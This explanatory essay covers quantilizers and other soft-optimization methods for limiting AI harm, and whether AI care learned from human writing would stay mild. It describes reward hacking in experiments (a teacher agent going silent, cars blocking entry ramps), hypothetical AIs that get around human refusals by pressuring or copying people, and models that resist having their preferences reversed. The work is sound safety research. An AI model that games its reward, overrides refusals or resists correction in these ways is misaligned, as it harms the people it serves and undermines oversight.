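A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a base distribution, which is a set of options and how likely each one normally is. With q = 0.1, it ranks the options by score, keeps the top 10%, and chooses among those with the same relative probabilities as before. Scores above the cutoff don't affect the choice, so a trick that scored a thousand times better than everything else would be no more likely to be chosen than if it had barely made the top 10%, whereas a soft maximizer would choose it almost every time.

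Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea in *Quantilizers* (2016). The base distribution could be the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely each one is. According to MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her work, the result would be a compromise between a human and a maximizer. For example, a quantilizer told to cure cancer would be unlikely to reduce cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness, because hardly anybody would do that.

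### The guarantee

Suppose option a has probability D(a) in the base distribution. Keeping only the top share q multiplies the probability of each remaining option by 1/q at most, so the quantilizer picks a with a probability Q(a) of no more than D(a)/q. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. The quantilizer's average cost is then

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a).

On average, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much harm as someone who chooses from the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer does at most 100 times as much. This limit helps whether the harm is lost freedom or something nobody has thought of, as long as normal plans seldom cause much of it.

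Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that this is the best possible guarantee of its kind. Suppose the hidden harm is whatever would be worst for the agent, limited only in its average over the base distribution. All of the harm then falls on the option whose probability the agent has increased by the largest factor, so the guarantee depends on that factor alone. Among agents that never increase a probability more than tenfold, a 0.1-quantilizer gets the highest average score, because it increases the probability of the best options by the full factor of 10 and drops the rest.

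There is no guarantee for an agent that picks something with zero probability in the base distribution. Carey points out that this also affects agents that maximize a weighted sum of the score and similarity to human behaviour. They usually settle on one plan, and any single plan has zero probability when the range of plans is continuous.

### The six plans

The table shows how quantilizers that rank the six plans by W would do, with the usual mix as the base distribution.

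| q | Bits | Average W | Average V | Chance of E or F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0 | 64.1 | 65.7 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 80.5 | 78.4 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 81.0 | 76.7 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 89.1 | 50.0 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 99.1 | 4.5 | 100% |

A 0.2-quantilizer picks better education, work and company (C) 94.5% of the time, so its care stays close to ordinary improvements. But the degenerate plans, E and F, have the highest scores, so lowering q never removes them. Their share grows in proportion to 1/q until they are the only plans left. At q = 0.01, people are on average no better off than if the AI had left them alone.

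If the AI ranks the plans by e × W − cost, a 0.1-quantilizer usually leaves people alone when the weight e is below 1.5, ends disease and poverty (B) when e is between 1.5 and 3, and picks C when e is above 3. Its chance of picking a degenerate plan never exceeds 1%, whereas a maximizer replaces humanity at any weight above 0.02. Quantilizing therefore makes a small weight fairly safe, but the AI will do much for people only if the weight is large.

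### Choosing q

In the table, q = 0.2 is best, but people would have to find this out without knowing V for every plan. The guarantee suggests a way to do so with one number about normal plans, the average number of points by which W overrates them. W overrates the mood drug (D) by 33 points, E by 94, F by 100 and the others by zero, which averages 0.42 over the base distribution. A quantilizer's average V must then be at least its average W minus 0.42/q. This lower bound is highest at q = 0.2, where it is 78.4, compared with 76.7 at q = 0.1 and about 47 at q = 0.01.

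*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Jeremy Gillen, 2023) develops this into a more general method. The agent has a probability distribution over what people might value, and a bound on how poorly that distribution fits their actual values across normal plans. It chooses the mix of plans that does best if the truth is as unfavourable as the bound allows. It optimizes harder when it knows more about human values. Unlike a plain quantilizer, it sometimes leaves out the highest-scoring plans because the estimates for them are too uncertain.

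The target is "bigger" because designers would not have to specify everything people care about. They could show the agent examples of one task done well and badly, and let it be uncertain about everything else. Gillen thinks a simple rule, such as being less sure about outcomes that are further from the examples, is much easier to learn than human values. He has in mind an agent that does limited tasks, such as helping with alignment research, and does not run the world.

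The error on normal plans is hard to estimate, however. A random sample of 100 plans from the table contains no D, E or F about a third of the time, and W then seems never to overrate anything. Such a sample can't rule out that 3% of all plans are overrated. If those plans were overrated by 100 points each, the average error would be 3 points, and a 0.1-quantilizer could lose up to 30 points. People would then be guaranteed little more than they have now.

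A commenter on Gillen's post argues that developers will always be tempted to let an agent optimize a little more. Each increase does little extra damage, so they may not notice that they have gone too far until it is too late. Gillen agrees, but hopes that a q derived from theory would be less tempting to change than one picked by hand.

### Costs the guarantee does not control

The guarantee limits harm only relative to the base distribution, so it is reassuring only if normal plans are safe. If one normal plan in a million causes an irreversible catastrophe, a 0.001-quantilizer could cause one in up to one of every thousand plans it picks. The size of the worst harm matters too. If one normal plan in a trillion would destroy something a quadrillion times as valuable as what is usually at stake, the average loss from normal plans is already 1,000 times the usual stakes, and the quantilizer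 could multiply that by up to 1,000.

Taylor's result also assumes that plans can be much worse than their scores but not much better. Carey shows that if errors can be unlimited in both directions, only pure imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. For example, suppose two plans are equally common and score 50 and 51. The first is worth 1,000 more than its score, and the second 1,000 less. The scores are right on average, but a 0.5-quantilizer always picks the second plan. Carey also shows that if plans can be much better than their scores but only slightly worse, the best guarantee comes from either full optimization or pure imitation, rather than from quantilizing.

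An AI with a strange standard might well underrate ordinary improvements. One example is the AI from earlier that mainly wants people to stay as they are. A 0.2-quantilizer with this standard nearly always leaves people alone, which lowers the average V from 65.7 to 50.0. Its care stays ordinary, but people would be better off if it chose at random.

### Many choices

Suppose an AI chooses a plan every year for a century, and nobody can reverse E or F. A 0.1-quantilizer has a 1% chance of choosing one of them each year, so it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in the century. With no selection, the chance would be about 10%.

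The risk can be much greater if the harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose a disaster takes ten steps, and one person in ten would take each step. If people decide on each step independently, only one in ten billion takes all ten. But if every step raises the score, an AI that quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.1 takes all of them with certainty. The gradual route from a mood drug to replacing humanity could work like this, with each step normal on its own.

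*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of choices, assuming that costs are independent. Its algorithm shows that this is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But the independence assumption rules out the ten-step disaster, the sort of case people would worry about most.

Gillen would instead have the agent quantilize over whole plans, choosing each action based on the earlier ones. This avoids the assumption, though a commenter doubts that an agent could often break plans into steps without approximating. It also loses most of the benefit, because the AI gets 3.3 bits of optimization for the whole century instead of 3.3 bits a year. The last row of the table is a rough calculation.

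| How the AI chooses | Average V of each year's plan | Chance of E or F within a century |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 65.7 | 10% |
| Top 10% of plans each year | 76.7 | 63% |
| Top 10% of hundred-year sequences | about 68 | about 15% |

### Who decides what is normal?

So far, most plans in the base distribution have been harmless. If half of all plans are versions of E or F, as in the altered mix, even a 0.5-quantilizer picks one of them every time. A new technology may therefore make a safe base distribution unsafe.

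People could avoid this by fixing the base distribution to what humans have done in the past, but then the AI could do little that is new. Arbital describes a quantilizer whose base distribution is what would happen if the AI did nothing, and notes that very good long-run outcomes may be improbable under that distribution. If only one normal plan in a million would end disease, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses it at most once in 100,000 times. The six-plan example makes good outcomes unusually easy to reach, because nearly 60% of its normal plans end disease and poverty.

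An action that is normal for a person may also have very different effects when a powerful AI does it. Many people have suggested to a friend that a mood drug might help. An AI that persuaded eight billion people to take one would be doing something unprecedented, even if each conversation was ordinary.

Nobody has acted with such powers, so the AI would need a model that predicts what trusted people would do in its place. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a model is a poor safeguard. They study agents kept close to the model by a limit on KL divergence, an approach they consider closely related to quantilization.

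Their argument concerns an ideal imitator that weighs every possible theory of how people behave and prefers simpler ones. For each theory there is a slightly longer one, in which people behave exactly the same until some unprecedented event and then maximize the agent's reward. Observations from before the event fit both theories equally well, so the imitator must give the longer theory some probability, and more such data doesn't help to rule it out. After the event, the agent can behave as the longer theory predicts without moving far from the imitator, even though real people would never behave that way. A quantilizer would multiply the probability of that behaviour by up to 1/q.

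Cohen and colleagues looked for signs of this in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and was also the model the agent had to stay close to. With a KL limit of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment scorer rated its empty replies as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used up most of the KL limit, but continuing it added almost no KL. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

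Ten nats means that the original model gave such conversations a probability of about one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even that small a share of real teachers would stay silent just after a student said, "I didn't want to bother you." GPT-3.5, as judge, rated the original model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in about 85% of comparisons, and above the 20-nat agent's in 89%. Limits of 10 and 20 nats are loose compared with that of a 0.1-quantilizer, which can move at most 2.3 nats from its base distribution. The silence was also simple for reasons unrelated to the reward, so the experiment supports only part of the theory.

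Their proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It considers several leading theories of how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true theory is among them, the imitator is never more likely than the real people to take a given action, so a quantilizer based on it would keep Taylor's guarantee relative to those people. These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and an AI that asked for help in every unfamiliar situation might do little else at first.

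### Would it remain a quantilizer?

Some critics regard a quantilizer as an ordinary maximizer with a limited output. Suppose the base distribution consists of random computer programs. A program n bits long has a probability of about 2^−n, so a quantilizer with q slightly smaller than that scores at least as well as the best n-bit program. Conversely, a maximizer that can output n bits can pick any entry in a fixed list of 2^n random programs, and the best of them will probably rank near the top 2^−n of all programs. A quantilizer is therefore about as powerful as a maximizer limited to log2(1/q) bits, and doubts about whether restricting a superintelligence's output would make it safe apply equally to quantilizing.

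This comparison is about scores, though, and how much harm a few bits can do depends on the base distribution. If the list contains plans that people might normally choose, the limited maximizer is doing best-of-n sampling. An option can win only if it appears in one of the n draws, which guarantees that its probability grows by at most a factor of n. For the six plans, the best of 10 draws has an average V of 76.3 and a 1% chance of being degenerate, almost the same as a 0.1-quantilizer. If the list contains random programs instead, a short program that builds a maximizer might be fairly common.

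A satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer because it accepts any plan that is good enough. Arbital points out that a quantilizer is not indifferent between becoming a maximizer and following another good enough plan. Aiming at one particular outcome would narrow the future more than its rule allows. The risk also depends on how often people would normally build a maximizer, not on how many ways there are to build one. If one normal plan in 10,000 hands control to a maximizer, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses such a plan at most once in 1,000 times.

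That protection weakens as people get used to delegating decisions to AI. If a tenth of normal plans involved handing control to a powerful optimizer and all of them scored well, a 0.1-quantilizer might choose only those plans. Gillen accepts that quantilizers aren't always stable in this sense, and suggests penalizing plans that would gain much more power than expected. A commenter mentions then-unpublished work by Alex Appel on stable quantilizers.

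### Experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games, each with a misleading score. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but got points for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to move forward without falling but got points for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring fraction q of human attempts, with q between 0.5 and 0.01. Humans made 901 attempts at the car game, 3,835 at the robot game and 380 at pinball.

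In all three games, agents that maximized the misleading score did badly on the real task, and the quantilizers beat them. But only the robot's 0.01-quantilizer did much better than imitating all the attempts, and the quantilizers for the other two games did somewhat worse. In theory, pinball should have been the best case, because it was the only game where Taylor's guarantee applied. Lack of data may partly explain why it wasn't, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games.

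Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a related guarantee that uses the correlation r between W and V under normal behaviour. They measure the distance from normal behaviour by the chi-squared divergence, χ², which for a q-quantilizer is 1/q − 1. If σ stands for the standard deviation of each measure under normal behaviour, then

gain in V ≥ (σ_V / r) × (gain in W / σ_W − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

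For the six plans, r is 0.92, so this guarantees an average V of at least 73.8 at q = 0.2 and 68.7 at q = 0.1. Both are above the 65.7 people get with no selection, but at q = 0.01 the guarantee falls to 39. Someone who had seen only plans A, B and C would measure a correlation of 0.99 and expect an average of at least 72 at q = 0.01, but the actual average is 50.

The chi-squared divergence penalizes rare, extreme behaviour far more heavily than KL divergence does. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, where a model did something extreme one time in 10,000, the KL divergence was 0.0024 nats, but the chi-squared divergence was about 10 million.

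Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in five settings, including traffic control, insulin dosing and a language model. Without a penalty, self-driving cars trained to raise the average speed blocked the entry ramps so that traffic on the motorway moved freely. The true score, based on commuting times, fell from −2,280 to −57,380. With the best chi-squared penalty, it rose to −1,150.

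In the insulin test, small deviations added up. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than normal each time looked almost normal one action at a time, but patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalizing unusual situations, such as extreme glucose levels, improved on normal treatment, but penalizing unusual actions did not. The language model's gains were small. Its true score rose from 16.37 to 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and to 16.81 with the usual KL penalty, and fell to 9.16 with neither.

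Staying close to normal behaviour also limited how much the policy improved. In a simulated pandemic, the best policy with a penalty scored −10.2, compared with −12.3 for normal behaviour and −2.7 for a policy trained on the true goal. Even the −10.2 depended on using the best penalty strength, which the researchers found by looking at the true score.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tried to train an agent without using the true score. They trained it for the worst goal that has a given correlation with the proxy, and in the main tests it did better in that worst case than the earlier method. They also found that agents trained by the earlier method still reached situations that never arise under normal behaviour, where no guarantee applies. The part of the system that estimates how unusual a situation is had not been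 trained enough, and training it more greatly reduced the problem. Their own method still requires choosing the correlation. The values that worked best ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to pick one.

The language-model test used a reward model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true score. Combining several reward models, a common precaution, improved the true score only slightly and protected less well against the worst case than the new method.

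## Would an AI trained on human data care in a mild way, and go on doing so?

Caps, aspirations and quantilizers all require somebody to design how an AI cares about people. The leftover kindness that Christiano and Soares argued about would be a by-product of training, so nobody would have chosen its form. It might still be mild, because human care usually has limits, and an AI that learned about care from human writing might have picked up those limits too.

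### What limits does human care have?

A parent wants their child to be healthy, and once the child is healthy, the parent gets on with other things. The parent wants this for that particular child, and would not swap them for a happier one. Most people who offer help will stop if the other person says no.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the last of these limits in an essay on being "nicer than Clippy", an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. He thinks niceness involves giving other agents' preferences some weight of their own, even when what they want seems pointless. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend their money filling their houses and gardens with paperclips. A liberal society would let them do this, though others might think of better uses for the money.

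A later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025), gives a reason to think an AI might pick up motives like these. Developers first train language models on a vast amount of human writing, so the models need concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on. Humans, by contrast, evolved without any concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not have made fitness their goal. Carlsmith accepts that an AI can understand a concept without caring about it, but he thinks having the concept early makes it more likely to shape what the AI wants.

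The table shows the effect of adding the three limits one at a time to the AI in the six-plan example, with a weight of 1 on human welfare.

| Form of care | Plan the AI picks | V |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | F. Replace humans | 0 |
| Welfare above 80 doesn't count | F. Replace humans | 0 |
| Also, only people now alive count | E. Permanent stimulation | 5 |
| Also, no plan that people like less than being left alone | D. Mood drug | 55 |

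As in the earlier examples, respect for refusal provides nearly all the protection, and a cap on welfare doesn't help. Attachment to particular people keeps the AI from replacing them, but not from using the electrodes on them.

People may also limit their care in a way the table leaves out, by wanting several things for each other and a reasonable amount of each. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) cites research suggesting that people generally prefer average results on all their goals to extreme results on a few. Suppose an AI adds up scores for pleasure, friendship and understanding. An ordinary good life scores 7 on each, for a total of 21, but electrodes score higher, with 30 for pleasure and 0 for the rest. If each score is capped at 10, the electrodes' total falls to 10 and the ordinary life scores higher. So separate limits can rule out an extreme plan that a single limit on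 total welfare would allow.

However, human writing also contains arguments for other kinds of care. Carlsmith points out that a total utilitarian with enough power would also replace people with whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, and an AI's training data would include plenty of utilitarian arguments. Even liberals override other people's boundaries to prevent torture or genocide, and an AI that copied this exception might decide that ordinary human life contains enough suffering to justify ignoring people's objections. Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes, thinks that niceness is "very contingent and specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures", and that AIs won't by default develop it in any way people would like.

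### Does an AI have to maximize what it values?

Alex Turner has argued that an agent's values need not work as a score to be maximized. A mother's love for her son affects what she notices, which ideas occur to her and which ones she drops. She doesn't keep a measure of his welfare and look for whatever would push it highest. She would refuse a pill that convinced her he was flourishing, because she cares about him and not about her own verdict. An agent that cares about the boy has a reason to avoid plans that would fool its own judgment, while an agent that wanted high marks from an internal grader would have a reason to look for them.

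This is harder to maintain when the agent compares a great many plans. If an AI imagines a million futures for humanity and picks the one its drives favour most, those drives function as a grader, whether or not the AI wants a high score. A defender of Turner's view could answer that an AI that really cared would distrust such a search, as sensible people distrust an offer that seems too good to be true.

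But that answer only covers plans that deceive the AI, and plan F doesn't deceive it. However closely an AI that cares about contentment inspects the minds, it will find that they are contented. Turner's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI would be fooled by its own mistakes, but a weaker reason to expect it to stay near ordinary improvements.

Carlsmith makes a narrower claim about motives that apply to actions rather than outcomes. An honest person checks that an action is honest enough and then decides on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action. Carlsmith compares this to recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs, which requires a less accurate concept of a cat than producing the most catlike picture possible. An AI could have a slightly odd concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and still behave honestly whenever it matters. If its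 respect for refusal worked the same way, the AI would only need to recognize a refusal when it encountered one.

A filter like this can still fail if the AI searches hard for a way around it, which Carlsmith considers one of the two biggest problems for his approach. An AI that never overrides a refusal but badly wants plan E could ask people for permission when they are at their most miserable, or persuade them a little at a time until nobody objects. The other is how much weight to give the filter. If it counts for too little, a large enough gain in W will outweigh it, but if it counts for too much, the AI may become obsessed with the smallest risk of breaking the rule and be of little use.

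### Options far outside training

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because it will have wider options. Carlsmith finds this plausible but not inevitable. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then test it thoroughly at its new level of capability before giving it more freedom. They could also keep training it on the work it actually does. If they checked a random sample of that work, the AI might be unable to tell the dangerous cases from the ones they check.

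He adds that image classifiers often cope well with unfamiliar pictures, though they still misclassify some that a person would never get wrong. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares show only that an AI's motives will not generalize perfectly, but they need to show that the failures will be catastrophic.

These replies are about AIs of intermediate ability that follow instructions from people who are still in charge. They are much less reassuring about an AI that already controls the Earth and has some leftover kindness, because nobody would be checking its work. Carlsmith doesn't claim otherwise, and he accepts for the sake of argument that if an AI's long-term goals are slightly wrong and it optimizes them extremely hard, people would find the resulting world almost worthless. He makes an exception for an AI that also gives some real weight to exactly the right values. He also calls it extremely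 dangerous to rely on strange motives in AIs smarter than humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares often point out that new technology exposed odd features of human desires. Contraception separated sex from having children, and ice cream showed that people's taste in food was stranger than anyone could have guessed from their ancestors' diet. Carlsmith replies in a footnote that this is mainly an argument that an AI's favourite world would differ from ours, not that the AI would disobey. That reply is reasonable if the aim is obedience, but for people who depend on the AI's kindness, its favourite world is what matters.

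Carlsmith is less sure how fragile human values are. The usual explanation for their fragility is extremal Goodhart, which he thinks also predicts that small differences between two humans' values would lead to disaster if either person optimized hard enough. Anyone who finds that hard to believe should either doubt the explanation or worry more about humans. One answer he mentions is that AIs differ from humans far more than humans differ from each other.

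Asking an AI what it would consider the best future for humanity might not settle the matter. Carlsmith describes a similar problem with cats. A current model asked for the most catlike picture possible produces a quite reasonable one. Researchers could also search for the image that a network classifies as a cat with the highest probability, and that image might look very different. He leans toward the search as the better test, because people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them either. An AI could sincerely describe a future full of schools and friendships and still prefer plan F once it had thought of it.

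### Would the limits survive reflection?

An AI might also change its values as it thinks about them. Suppose it wants people to have both health and freedom. In hospitals it will give up two units of people's freedom for one unit of health, but in people's homes it will give up one unit of health for one unit of freedom. If it makes both trades, people end up with the same health as before and one unit less freedom. An AI that noticed this would have a reason to use the same exchange rate everywhere.

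Yudkowsky has long argued that powerful AIs will remove such inconsistencies, so people can expect them to behave as if they were maximizing one consistent utility function. Carlsmith is very sceptical. The relevant theorems don't mention time, so they don't rule out an agent that refuses to lie today and will refuse tomorrow, but doesn't try to minimize its lies overall. The losses from being inconsistent may also be small. A person who wants to succeed in life will usually gain more from going to the gym or taking a public speaking class than from making their preferences consistent.

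Consistency wouldn't necessarily make an AI's care extreme, either. The sum of three scores, each capped at 10, is a consistent utility function. The danger is that the AI might settle on a different function. If it decided that pleasure, friendship and understanding were all forms of one thing, and dropped the separate caps, it would again prefer the electrodes by 30 to 21.

The AI's other goals could also compete with its care for humans. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a large mix of preferences is likely to include at least one that is open-ended, so the AI will always want a bit more matter and energy. Carlsmith objects that they haven't shown an AI would have such a mix, and that its other motives might outweigh the open-ended one. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, even care that is easy to satisfy would have to compete for resources, which favours plans that use few of them, such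 as F.

Training for competence may also make the AI search harder. Carlsmith takes especially seriously the argument that AIs might be ambitious because people will want them to pursue long projects tenaciously. An AI that learned to plan thoroughly at work could plan just as thoroughly for human welfare. But Carlsmith notes that companies mostly want results within years, not across the whole future of the universe. An AI might also pursue a long project only because someone told it to, without caring about the result for its own sake.

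A commenter on Carlsmith's essay expects training to aim an AI's main planning at completing tasks, and to add norms only as a kind of outer shell. The commenter suggests that humans hold their norms deeply largely because they find it rewarding to think of themselves as good people. If that is right, an AI could learn from human writing how considerate people behave without acquiring what keeps them considerate. Neither the commenter nor Carlsmith offers a direct test of this.

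Finally, an AI's concepts may change as it learns more about the world. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI whose concept of lying depends on an outdated picture of physics and no longer applies properly once the AI learns better physics. The concept of refusal could change in a similar way. An AI that came to think of a person as a pattern of information might run a slightly more agreeable copy, ask the copy for permission, and count its answer as the person's own. Even an AI whose concepts stayed the same could build a successor that did not respect refusals, just as a satisficer can build a maximizer.

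### The shape of language models' preferences

Researchers can at least look at what current models prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, then calculated the utilities that best explained each model's choices. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in less than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes.

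To see how much models care about numbers, they asked about different quantities of the same thing, such as lives in a given country or the well-being of a given person. They then fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the quantity, and a and b are numbers fitted separately for each item. The fit was often very good, and they dropped items for which it was poor.

On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 is worth as much as going from 1 million to 10 million. Care of this shape has diminishing returns but no cap. However, a good logarithmic fit is only weak evidence that the models' care has no cap, because a curve that levels off very gradually can look much like a logarithm over a limited range.

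A logarithm would still make an AI's care fairly mild in some ways. If helping each person takes c units from the AI's other goals, and each unit always matters equally, the AI stops after helping N = a/c people. It would also be cautious about gambling with lives. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models value a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible results. If that held exactly, an AI with logarithmic utility would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and an even chance of saving 10,000 or 1.

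But the curve covers only how many people the AI helps, not what it counts as help, so an AI with diminishing returns could still rank F above C.

Some of the models' preferences were also strange. GPT-4o traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. These exchange rates are very sensitive to small differences in utility. If two countries have the same a, the rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a), so with a = 0.3, a gap of 0.7 in b gives a rate of about 10 to 1. The exact figure therefore deserves little confidence, but the direction of the preference is harder to dismiss. It shows that a model trained on human writing can have preferences that few people would endorse. Mazeika and colleagues say the same model may deny these preferences if asked directly.

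They also tested whether models act on their preferences when they can answer freely, by asking, for example, which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the measured utilities guide the models' answers, but choosing among a museum's paintings is a far smaller search than one through every possible future for humanity.

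In another test, the researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. The larger the model, the more it tended to dislike reversals of its strongest preferences. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean current models resist having their values changed. If the pattern held in much more capable systems, it would help preserve care that began mild, but would also make bad care harder to correct.

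Developers can still change these preferences by further training. In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to agree with a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members were AI-generated characters based on US census data. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The training moved the model's stated preferences closer to the public's, or at least a simulated public's, for outcomes that people can easily describe and judge. The result doesn't show what the model would prefer among outcomes nobody has thought of.

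### Holding a set point

An AI with mild care has to stop when people have enough. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models can do this in very simple simulations. They ran each test ten times on each of two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with 100 steps per run. At each step, the model chose how much to consume, then saw the new state, its rewards and the full history.

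In the first of these tests, the model had to keep a single level near a target while random changes lowered it by one unit per step on average. The model earned one point for each unit it added but lost 110 points on every step that the level was 11 units above the target, so it could not score well by overshooting. The second test had two independent levels of this kind. In the third, the model divided up to ten units per step between two totals with diminishing returns. By direct calculation, keeping the totals equal earns about 337 points over 100 steps, while putting everything into the first total earns about 232 before the penalty for imbalance.

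In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta tested two LLMs. Both mostly kept a single level on target. When they had to manage two levels, they often pushed one far above its target or neglected the other, and one model consumed more on each step than on the step before. In the test with diminishing returns, both models frequently put everything into one total and ignored the other. A hint about the need for balance helped a lot but didn't prevent every failure.

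The models often behaved sensibly for a while before failing, and they usually did not recover. This is discouraging for the idea that caring about several separate needs would keep an AI moderate, since even two needs were too many for these models.

It is less clear that the models overshot because they were maximizing. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that a model may start to copy its own recent actions and stop responding to the situation. A model that repeats "add 5" because it has just written "add 5" twenty times will overshoot without maximizing anything. They also suggest that training combines different goals at fixed rates of exchange, which would make it reasonable for a model to concentrate on one. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the model only the current state. If the overshooting disappeared, copying would be the more likely cause.

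A fourth test involved a resource that regrows. Under Pihlakas and Kuriakose's formula, an agent that starts with the full stock of 20 units can take 5 per step forever, but one that takes everything gets only 1 unit per step from then on. GPT-4o mini let the stock grow to its maximum and then took too little. The other model took too much, though it never used it all up.

In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of language models showed less restraint than groups of humans in a game with a shared supply of apples. The humans usually finished with apples left over, whereas the language models tended to use up everything. Human groups still did well under almost all conditions in a longer version with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth. The researchers didn't test the language models on that version because the models had already exhausted the apples within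 250 steps of the shorter game. The models' training data presumably included many warnings about overfishing and overgrazing, so reading about human restraint was not enough to make them act on it, though poor planning may explain their behavior as well as greed does.

A far more capable AI would probably pass all these tests, since they require only arithmetic and attention. Passing would show that it could hold human welfare at a set level if someone told it to, but not that it would want to stop at that level or would use means that people accept.
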